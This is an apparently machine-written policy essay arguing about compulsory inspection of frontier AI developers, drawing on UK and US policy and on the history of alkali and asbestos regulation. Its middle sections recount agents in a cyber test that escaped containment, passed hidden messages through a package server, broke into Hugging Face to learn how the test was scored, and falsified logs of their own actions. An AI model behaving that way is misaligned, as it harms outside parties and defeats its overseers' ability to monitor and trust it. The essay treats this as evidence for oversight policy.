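# Mandatory external inspection of frontier AI training and deployment

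## What inspecting an AI developer means

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or at helping someone make a biological weapon, and publish some of the results. In an inspection, outsiders with a legal right of access examine a company's systems, records, staff or premises, whether or not the company agrees.

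A legislator considering a right to inspect AI developers has to decide who may check a company's claim that its new model is safe, and whether the company can refuse. The timing of the check also matters a good deal, because for much of the time a model exists, only its developer can see it.

### One model, from plan to update

Before training a new model, a developer's staff decide how much computing power the run will use, what data will go in and which dangerous abilities they will test for along the way. Outsiders may notice a data centre being built, but they cannot see the plan itself. They can read the company's safety framework, the published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts the allocation of computing power, the training process and governance records among the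 non-public information that an outside auditor would need.

Training then adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Engineers save copies during the run, called checkpoints, which they can run and test much as they would a finished model. Later phases often train the model on tasks such as writing code or operating a computer, and software scores its attempts. Outsiders see none of this unless the company shows them or something goes wrong in public.

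Models undergo safety tests during and after training, and outsiders sometimes take part. Most of these outsiders have tested checkpoints through an API, which lets them send the model prompts and receive its replies, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Some have also had access to variants without the usual refusals, which better show what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. But testers still see only the model's output, not the training data or any internal results the company chose to leave out of its report. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad finding.

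Before releasing a model, and sometimes without ever releasing it, the company uses it for its own work, which is called internal deployment. Engineers give the model coding and research tasks, often as an agent that acts on a computer with little step-by-step direction. Monitoring software tracks the agents' actions and flags activity that looks harmful. Testing through an API does not normally cover this internal use or its monitoring, because the API connects the tester to the model but not to the live systems around it.

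Two outside groups have had deeper access. In March 2026, a staff member at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that this exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days on site at OpenAI. They were investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped the closed environment of an internal test and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Even on site, the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

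Once a developer releases a model, anyone can probe it. Users report failures and researchers publish attacks. But the developer still holds the records of how people use the model and knows how its safeguards work internally. If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can run the model on their own machines and study it far more closely, but the developer can no longer recall the copies.

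After release, the company keeps adjusting the model and rewriting the software around it, and users find new things to do with it. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions may therefore mislead within days or weeks. An outsider may notice that the model behaves differently this month, while the company knows what it changed.

### What each kind of scrutiny compels

People in this debate use "evaluation", "audit" and "inspection" loosely, sometimes for the same visit. A useful way to distinguish them is by what each requires a company to do even if it doesn't want to.

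*Evaluation* means testing what a model can do or how it behaves. A company can evaluate its own model, invite an outsider to do it, or decline, unless a law or code requires it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators.

In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators get access like an employee's to a company's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working at its offices. The first was METR's three-week assessment at Anthropic, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised more. So far companies have granted this access by contract, so a company can refuse to sign, but once it signs it is bound by the contract's terms.

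An *audit* checks a company's practices and claims against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information and to examine the whole organisation, including internal deployment. They write that developers who share such information now usually do so under bespoke contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and that these developers can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. A duty to hire an auditor is narrower than a duty to show the auditor everything, and how much the developer must show depends on the statute's wording.

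*Supervision* is continuing oversight by officials who can demand information and have wide discretion over how to act on it. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, takes the idea from banking. Bank supervisors can review internal documents, interview employees at all levels and look at new products before they go on sale, without first opening a formal investigation. If something worries them, they can offer informal advice, require a change or move to enforcement. Wills argues that the same powers would let officials learn of a jump in capability that an AI developer has not announced and monitor how the company uses its own models.

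*Licensing* forbids an activity to anyone without permission. In Wills's scheme, it provides the legal basis for supervision. A statute would bar companies from, for example, training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision, and officials could revoke a licence in extreme cases. Licensing differs somewhat from the other terms because it directly controls whether a company may act. It lets outsiders inspect the company only if the law makes access a condition of the licence.

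A *right of entry* is the most direct answer to the legislator's second question. It allows officials onto the company's premises and makes it unlawful for the company to keep them out. Charnock and colleagues cite American laws governing on-site examination in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

The table orders these arrangements by how compulsory they are. It identifies examples that come from other industries or are only proposals.

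| Arrangement | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing; it chooses whether to share a model | The UK's AI Security Institute |
| Embedded assessment | Whatever it agreed to by contract | METR at Anthropic, March 2026 |
| Compulsory audit | Hire an outside auditor | Illinois, SB 315 |
| Request for information or model access | Hand over documents, or open a model to official testing | The EU's AI Act |
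| Supervision | Answer officials continuously and make the changes they require | US banks; Wills proposes it for AI |
| Licensing | Obtain permission before training above a threshold | Proposal by Wills |
| Right of entry | Let officials onto its premises | US nuclear plants; a clause tabled in the UK may go this far for AI |

The depth of an inspection is separate from whether it is compulsory, although the table may suggest that the two rise together. METR's contract gave it access to monitoring systems that a compulsory audit of paperwork might never examine. Brundage and colleagues grade depth on their own scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and judge levels three and four not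 yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Even if a legislature granted a right of entry now, its inspectors could not give the strongest kind of assurance.

### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

Britain has done a lot of testing that no law requires. The government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and it tests frontier models with developers' permission, often before release. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In another Lords debate, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the government's speaker counted more than 30 tests in a couple of months. The tests measured models against red lines that include deception and self-replication.

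Then some of the access stopped. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a September 2026 Bloomberg report that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities judged them secure. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* describes a request rather than an instruction, and adds that Anthropic responded by stopping British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1. In either case, AISI had no legal right to the model and so could not compel access.

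Lobbying restored the institute's access. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again see leading models before release. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that it had already resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Bloomberg asked how long the access would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was confident Britain would be able to test the latest generation.

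The government had not planned a law to secure this access. In April an MP or peer asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied in writing that the great majority of AI systems should be "regulated at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), an approach that focuses on those who apply a model rather than those who train it. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A day later, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support a backbencher's bill against superintelligent systems but were exploring narrower measures on national security. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human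 Rights called for an AI bill that same month.

A second committee asked for one in November, with more detail about access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's expertise but says it "is not a regulator". The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anything will happen when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's own. The ten gaps they list include no statutory power of access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, and weak controls on training and internal deployment.

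The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. AISI would supply the technical evidence, ministers would decide what risks to accept, and the regulator would enforce those decisions.

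One compulsory power may come through amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals mainly with essential services such as energy and health. Narayan promised to look at amendments in the October speech. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said that the speech contained "no new regulatory power", and that even a duty to report incidents might apply to the operators of essential services and not to the AI companies.

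Within days the government tabled a clause that looks stronger. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and sanction those that do not comply. A developer could count as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or a data centre uses its model. Smith opposes the clause and interprets its reach broadly, so the table above lists it only as a possible right of entry. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, which cites cyberattack figures for November, still describes the bill as "upcoming". It also reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international guardrails that include checks on developers by independent experts.

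### Diffuse and unverified harm

The break-in at Hugging Face had an identifiable victim and left traces that investigators could follow. A *diffuse* harm is harder to trace because it spreads over many people or a long time, so no single case proves its cause. Suppose a chatbot's design leads some users to keep talking to it late into the night, and they sleep worse. Any one of them might be sleeping badly for other reasons. To find out whether the chatbot is a cause, someone would have to compare usage and sleep across many people, and the company holds the usage records. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI among the risks that auditors should examine.

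An *unverified* harm is one that somebody has alleged but nobody independent has confirmed or ruled out. Suppose a former employee claims that an unreleased model copied customers' files during a test, and the company denies it. The harm may involve only one incident and a few victims, so it need not be diffuse. Logs on the company's servers could show what happened, but an outsider without access to them has only the two accounts.

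## Whether inspection should be compulsory

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not realise this until 20 July. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion, stopped it and announced it. The delay is relevant to whether inspection should be compulsory because a developer may fail to tell outsiders about a danger either because it is hiding the danger or because it has not noticed it.

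### The breach and who disclosed it

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had tried to seal the test environment from the internet. A research model the company never intended to release did most of the damage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

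Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet through an internal server that supplied them with software packages, then used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the test's solutions, but outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked. The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

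OpenAI had several chances to catch this earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that an internal team had noticed in late May that an agent was using the package server as a message board, and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to the test. They let the test continue. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the server, responders found signs of an administrator-level takeover. They took the server offline and fixed the flaws they had found, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built a new message board.

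The public first heard of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company wrote that an autonomous agent system had got into its servers, that it did not know which model was behind the attack, and that it had told law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind only after a new alert on 19 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had.

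OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. Three days later it promised a technical report but gave no date for it (Fortune, 2026). In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. News of the May message boards came out at a security conference in early August, and the fullest account of the missed alerts appeared on 26 August.

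Wijk and colleagues published their findings the same day. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, that about 700 had joined the attack, and that some had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the researchers' report, so the public learned these facts with the company's consent.

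Another fact may have emerged without compulsory inspection. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported 27 such incidents. No court has tested the allegation, and the figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

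Other developers had similar problems. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing, Axios reported. An earlier METR report, published in May, was based on internal models and non-public information from Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

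### What the incidents prove

The failures at OpenAI show that a leading developer's own checks can fail together. The sealed environment leaked, staff misjudged the alarms, and one team's observation never reached the people who needed it. Other developers have reported comparable failures, so carelessness at OpenAI is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, so it wasn't hiding it, and a duty to report would have produced no report that week. An inspector who visited in June and asked whether any agent had reached the internet without permission might have connected the May observation with the alert. The inspector might also have missed the connection, as OpenAI's own staff did with better access.

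The incidents are much weaker evidence of catastrophic risk. Hugging Face said that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, whose names suggested a link to the test or a related test. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the incidents that leading developers had disclosed by early November had not caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they ran without the protections that OpenAI puts on its products.

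OpenAI nevertheless called the breach a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators used the same phrase in Planned Obsolescence, adding that it might be the last. That is a judgement about what more capable models will do. Whether these agents would have done something worse under other circumstances is directly relevant to that judgement. The limited damage does not answer that question, and METR and Redwood Research had agreed with OpenAI to leave it out of their investigation.

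### The argument for compulsion

The case for a legal right to inspect runs as follows.

1. The developer holds most of the evidence about whether its models are dangerous and its safeguards work.
2. People outside the company bear part of the harm when they don't.
3. Competition rewards a developer for saying little.
4. Access that depends on consent can end when consent does.

Therefore, somebody whom the developer cannot refuse should be able to examine the evidence.

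The breach supports the claim about evidence fairly well, although there is a limit to it. Hugging Face could use its logs to reconstruct what the attacker had done inside its own systems, but it could not tell who the attacker was or that similar behaviour had been going on for two months. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, while OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Britain has already temporarily lost access to American models, which shows that consent can be fragile.

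The claim about competition is the most open to dispute. OpenAI published a long and unflattering account of its failures, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. But they did so after Hugging Face had made the subject public, so it is hard to know what they would have disclosed otherwise. Relying on developers' goodwill also affects outside investigators. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their substantive claims.

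Existing law already gives authorities ways to compel evidence, which its defenders can cite against mandatory inspection. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. Both demands came after the breach was public, so the case for inspection has to rest on the earlier period, when no victim has complained and no prosecutor knows what to ask for. At OpenAI, that period lasted from May to mid-July.

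### Why Wills prefers supervision to fixed rules

A right to inspect does not determine what inspectors check. Under fixed rules, legislators decide in advance what a developer must do, and officials check whether it did. Wills instead proposes supervision in which officials inspect first and then decide what to require.

His main reason is that the technology changes faster than legislators can rewrite rules. The message boards are an example, since someone drafting a statute in 2025 would probably not have thought to forbid agents from passing notes in the directory names of a package server. A broad rule such as "contain your agents" would have covered this, but officials would still have had to find out whether OpenAI's containment worked, which requires something close to supervision.

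Wills also argues that supervision makes sense when many of the most serious risks remain speculative, because it lets a government gain expertise and early warning now and impose heavier limits only if the evidence warrants them. He points to aviation, nuclear power and drug safety as fields where companies know more than the officials who supervise them.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues in its abstract that governments should use supervision only where no other approach can achieve the objective, the objective outweighs the risks of official discretion, and supervision could work. The paper concedes that supervisors may act arbitrarily, leave companies unsure how to comply, or become too deferential to the industry. It proposes addressing these risks through careful institutional design and good hiring, so the case for supervision depends on a government's ability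 to do both.

### Laws that stop at the company door

The research model behind the breach was never going on sale, and only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it. A law that takes effect when a company releases a model would not have applied to it.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how four laws and proposals treated models used only inside the developer as of January 2026. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, was the weakest on this point. It would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but it defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody. Its ban on non-compliant deployment therefore would not cover a model that the developer uses only internally.

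California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to review their risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every quarter. Neither law defines "extensively", so it is unclear whether a research model with a handful of users would count, even if its agents could do a lot of damage.

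The European Union's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Kwon and Casper think this includes most internal deployment, although nobody has tested the boundaries. But a company has to submit the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when it places the model on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mainly see the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

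Even with a strong power to demand documents, officials can't ask about an internal model unless they know it exists. Under New York's registration requirement, they would learn who the developers are, but not what those developers run internally. Internal models also change without a release that would signal the change. Kwon and Casper describe a system assessed in January that the company retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. If the company judges each change immaterial, it need not disclose anything new until the next quarterly summary. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a poorly drawn line between material and immaterial changes could burden legitimate research, which is one reason legislators have left it vague.

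### Objections and replies

Inspectors with access to weights and trade secrets might let them leak, and Wills accepts that this access would make inspectors a target for hackers. They can reduce the risk by working at the developer's offices and leaving the material there. Wijk and colleagues read about 1,300 records of agents' actions, including the models' raw reasoning, under this kind of arrangement, and OpenAI kept commercially sensitive details out of the published version. Material is also at some risk on the developer's own systems. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets in July. But every extra person with access adds some risk, so a statute should specify what inspectors may copy.

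Governments may not have enough people who could do the work. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who contributed to the Trump administration's AI strategy, made this point in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026, with a disclaimer that its views are not OpenAI's), writing that nobody he knew in the administration had experience of frontier AI. Senior officials had dismissed the new head of the government's AI testing centre within days of his appointment, and the centre's staff were reportedly under orders to stop work. An inspectorate in that condition could give false assurance. The best reply is that few people are needed. Three investigators produced the independent account of the Hugging Face breach, though AI agents did much of the analysis. Officials also have little chance of becoming competent if they never see inside a developer.

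Ball explains that each week of delay is expensive because developers recover much of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. He adds that engineers improve safeguards by watching large numbers of people use a model, which they cannot do before it is released. Both points are reasons not to hold back a release, but they are much weaker objections to inspecting a model during training or internal use, when an inspection need not stop anything unless it finds a serious fault. Developers would still have to pay for staff time and secure facilities.

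Inspection might also favour large companies, which can absorb the cost, or foreign ones, which might escape inspection. A size threshold can exempt small developers. Anthropic's framework for its draft federal bill would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. But Anthropic is itself a large developer, so its draft will not reassure people who suspect that incumbents shape the rules. A legislature can apply the same duties to every developer that sells in its market, including foreign ones, but it would struggle to send inspectors to premises abroad. The resulting disadvantage to domestic developers is easy to overstate, because they can keep selling to foreign customers if inspection does not block sales.

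Ball's central criticism is that the government required approval without publishing a standard for it. President Trump had set up a supposedly voluntary testing programme by executive order, and Ball argued that it had become a licensing regime in practice. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, which The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* indicates lasted until 1 July, and OpenAI was apparently limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. Nobody, including the officials, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Ball expected officials to keep refusing approval until they had a standard, and he doubted that they could write a good one soon.

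This is a serious objection to a power to block releases at will, although Ball thinks the government is right that something must be done about catastrophic risk. The objection applies less to a right to inspect, which officials could hold without any power of approval and use to gather facts for a standard. But Wills's supervisors would have discretion to delay a model as well as examine it, so the objection also applies to his scheme. A legislator can avoid much of the objection by giving officials broad access and requiring published grounds before they stop anything.

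### What the alternatives leave hidden

*Transparency rules* are the most common alternative in American states. According to Tam, in *United States*, California's law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident in California and 72 hours in New York. These rules are cheap, and they give outsiders commitments to judge a company by. But the states receive summaries of internal risk assessments without the underlying data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for verifying the summaries. Companies also cannot report incidents they miss, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff saw an alert but thought it unimportant.

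*Whistleblower protection* can reveal what a company knows but conceals. California protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel for raising concerns. An insider may point to a document that an inspector would not think to request. But the employee has to recognise the problem and accept a risk to their career, even with legal protection. The team that saw the message board in May would have needed to recognise that it was more than odd behaviour. Faults remain hidden if no employee understands them, or if they become visible only when somebody combines several teams' records.

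*Liability* makes developers pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to take care without officials having to specify how. California is asking a court for an injunction and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every proven violation. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the federal computer crime law. A lawsuit can force a developer to disclose internal records, but only after someone has suffered harm and identified a defendant. Hugging Face could not name a defendant until OpenAI linked the attack to its agent. Near misses rarely reach court because they have no victim.

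These tools would also make inspection work better, because officials can learn from an incident report or an employee's tip that an internal model exists and where to look. That helps with the circular weakness in powers to demand documents, which is that officials must already know what to ask for. Liability helps least with diffuse harm, because when no single victim can prove the cause, nobody can bring the case that would open the company's records.

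## Earlier inspection regimes for harms that were spread out and disputed

Governments dealt with spread-out and disputed harms long before AI. British alkali works, British asbestos factories and American makers of leaded petrol caused damage that was hard to trace to one company or hard to prove at all. Nuclear inspectors faced concealment instead, as when Iraq hid a weapons programme from them while they were regularly visiting its declared nuclear site.

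### Acid gas and the Alkali Act

Alkali works used the Leblanc process to make soda, a raw material for glass and soap. The first step, treating salt with sulphuric acid, gives off hydrogen chloride gas, which forms hydrochloric acid in damp air. By the early 1820s neighbours were accusing the works of causing a nuisance, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *Galligu*. The works sent the gas up tall chimneys, which spread the damage over a wider area and so made it harder to trace.

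*The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862-1890* (Hawes, 1995) describes a Lancashire town that by the early 1860s had sixteen chemical works, six copper works and thirteen glass factories. In 1862 landowners told a House of Lords committee that acid gas had blighted their vegetation and lowered the value of their land, and that suing was expensive and uncertain.

One local judge tried to make suing easier. In January 1863 he awarded a farmer, William Ratcliffe, £11 for crops ruined by fumes from a copper smelter. He reasoned that even if fifty firms had caused the pollution, a victim could recover the full sum from any one of them, and that firm could then pursue the others. His rule would have largely solved the problem of diffuse harm through litigation, but higher courts rejected it, and a company again had to pay only for damage that someone could trace to its own works.

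The manufacturers had meanwhile accepted regulation. Before the Lords committee met, some of them had drafted controls with Lord Derby, one of the complaining landowners, and the trade agreed to the most important one, that each works would condense 95% of its acid gas. Hawes thinks that the threat from the courts and a promise to free them from other nuisance laws encouraged them to cooperate. They also knew how to comply. The Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate* explains that a manufacturer, William Gossage, had invented a tower in 1836 that could condense the gas almost completely. No law required the trade to use this remedy for the next 27 years.

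Parliament passed the Alkali Act in 1863, initially for five years. The Act required alkali works to condense at least 95% of their hydrochloric acid gas. The Board of Trade appointed a chemist, Robert Angus Smith, as inspector, gave him four sub-inspectors and left him to work out how to check compliance. Smith had some experience of disputed evidence, having campaigned to reform scientific testimony in the courts, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *Robert Angus Smith and the pressure for wider and tighter pollution regulation*. The inspectors could enter a works by day or night without notice, as long as they did not interrupt production.

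To check a percentage, the inspectors needed to know how much gas a works produced and how much escaped. They could calculate the first figure from the salt used, since every 100 tonnes yields about 62 tonnes of hydrogen chloride. For the second, they drew a measured sample from the flue, dissolved the acid out of it and tested the strength of the solution. They then multiplied the result by the flow of gas up the chimney, which they measured with an instrument designed by Alfred Fletcher, the sub-inspector for the western district. Under the percentage limit, a works that used 100 tonnes of salt could release about three tonnes of gas, and the inspectors could enforce that limit without showing which field the gas had damaged.

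Smith preferred advice to prosecution, but he did prosecute some firms, the first two of them from St Helens. Hawes concludes that the inspectors eventually limited the release of hydrogen chloride. But manufacturers poured much of the condensed acid into the local brook, where it mixed with drainage from huge heaps of sulphurous waste. The mixture gave off hydrogen sulphide, which people could smell up to eight miles from the stream. Complying with the Act had helped worsen a second nuisance that the Act did not cover.

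Smith's inspections gave him evidence for wider laws. A percentage limit lets a growing works release more gas every year, so in 1874 Parliament added a limit on the concentration of acid in the escaping gas. The *Alkali, &c. Works Regulation Act 1906* kept both limits, and its amended text sets the concentration limit at 0.46 grams per cubic metre. In his report for 1874, Smith used health statistics, some from St Helens, to challenge the trade's claim that chemical fumes were good for people. He later told a royal commission that it was "absolutely essential" to make the drainage from the waste heaps harmless. An Act of 1881 required works to keep acid and alkali waste apart.

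The manufacturers were much less cooperative about this than they had been in 1863. The remedies were expensive and uncertain, the trade was in a slump, and the manufacturers warned that regulation would ruin the town. The inspectors again struggled to assign blame, because they could not tell whose waste was draining from heaps that were decades old. Pollution in St Helens was much lower by 1890, but Hawes attributes an important part of the improvement to the decline of the Leblanc process.

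### Asbestos

Factory inspectors first warned about asbestos in 1898, when one of them, Lucy Deane, reported that the dust had injured workers. A London doctor gave a second warning to a government inquiry in 1906, which Gee and Greenberg describe in *Asbestos*. His patient had worked in an asbestos factory's carding room, where machines comb the fibres, and claimed to be the only survivor of the ten people in the room when he started. Nobody checked whether the other nine had died. The inspectorate looked into asbestos again in 1917 and decided there was too little evidence to act.

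In 1924, a doctor published the case of Nellie Kershaw, an asbestos spinner who had died. In February 1928, Glasgow's medical officer told the inspectorate about an asbestos worker in hospital with scarred lungs and no obvious cause other than asbestos. To find out whether this was a coincidence, the inspectorate sent a medical inspector, Edward Merewether, into the factories. An engineering inspector, Charles Price, later studied how to control the dust.

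Merewether and Price (1930), in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression*, estimated that about 2,200 people in Britain worked every day with pure or nearly pure asbestos dust. Merewether examined 374 of them, recorded their medical and working histories, and had 133 X-rayed. He excluded 11 whose earlier jobs in other dusty trades might explain what he found. Of the remaining 363, 95 (26.2%) definitely had fibrosis, a scarring that gradually destroys the lung's ability to work. He found no clear case among people with less than five years' exposure. Among the 21 who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years, about four in five had the disease. (Gee and Greenberg give 66% for this group, which is lower than the original figure.)

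Merewether warned readers not to apply the 26% to the whole industry, because he had deliberately chosen many long-serving workers. After correcting for this, he put the rate at slightly under one in eight. But with one exception he had examined only people who were at work that day, which left out those too ill to work, so the true rate was probably higher.

A doctor with one hospital patient could only suspect a cause, but Merewether's survey let him compare workers by length of service and by how dusty their jobs were, and he found that the disease increased with both. He needed access to the factories to do this. Requiring proof of harm before allowing an inspection is a problem because sometimes only an inspection can provide the proof.

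Inspectors needed more than a right of entry to get this evidence. They had been able to enter asbestos works for decades, and two of them had visited one in 1898. Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late*, rejects the charge that they were negligent, arguing that the industry was small, the disease developed slowly and resembled tuberculosis, and sick workers left and dropped out of the inspectors' sight. He is convincing about the period after 1928, when the inspectorate went from one hospital case to regulations in under four years, but less convincing about the thirty years before. His reasons explain why routine visits found little, but they were also good reasons to trace the workers who had left.

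Officials negotiated the regulations with the manufacturers first and the trade unions afterwards. Merewether had written that factories would need to bring dust below the level then found in spinning, one of the less dusty jobs, to stop the disease from developing fully within a working lifetime. A committee of two inspectors and three company representatives adopted one type of spinning, under good conditions, as its "dust datum" and called for controls on dustier work. The datum left little margin for error, because spinners in the survey had fibrosis too, although it took longer to appear. It was also defined by comparison with a process, so inspectors had no figure to measure against.

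At a conference in March 1931, the manufacturers took "strong exception" to keeping records of their ventilation tests for inspectors to examine. They also opposed a ban on young people in certain jobs, and the inspectorate agreed that those already employed could stay. The unions wanted the rules to also cover spinning, but the deputy chief inspector thought this unnecessary and likely to provoke the employers. Bartrip points out that neither side changed the draft much and that the unions' own medical adviser welcomed the result.

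Britain's asbestos regulations, which took effect in March 1932, applied to factories and workshops that handled asbestos, but not to occasional exposure or work on board ships. In practice, attention centred on manufacturers, although people who installed or removed asbestos often breathed more dust. In the United States, a study published in 1964 found asbestosis in 339 of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure. The British rules may have been worded more broadly than they were enforced. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held by a majority that they could protect a lorry driver who had breathed asbestos dust at a power station in the 1950s.

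Inspectors rarely prosecuted. Gee and Greenberg repeat a common claim that there were only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968, but official records can't confirm it. A minister told Parliament that no records were available of cases before 1964, and that between 1964 and 1970 two firms faced a total of four charges and paid £220 in fines (Hansard, 1974). New regulations in 1969 led to many more prosecutions, with 120 successful ones by the end of 1975 and fines totalling £7,800 (Hansard, 1976). The average fine was only £65, so penalties hardly changed even though inspectors went to court more often.

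Whether the 1931 regulations worked depends on which victims are counted. Bartrip notes that the inspectorate recorded twice as many asbestosis deaths in 1957 as in 1931, while asbestos imports had grown more than sevenfold. This comparison overstates the regulations' success, because people who died in 1957 had breathed the dust years earlier, when imports were lower. The epidemiologist Richard Doll provided better evidence in 1955, when he found that disease was declining among factory workers as fewer of them had worked under the old conditions. But asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer that appears about 40 years after exposure on average, and nobody had designed the dust datum to prevent it. A 1999 estimate projected 250,000 future cases in the European Union over 35 years.

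### Leaded petrol

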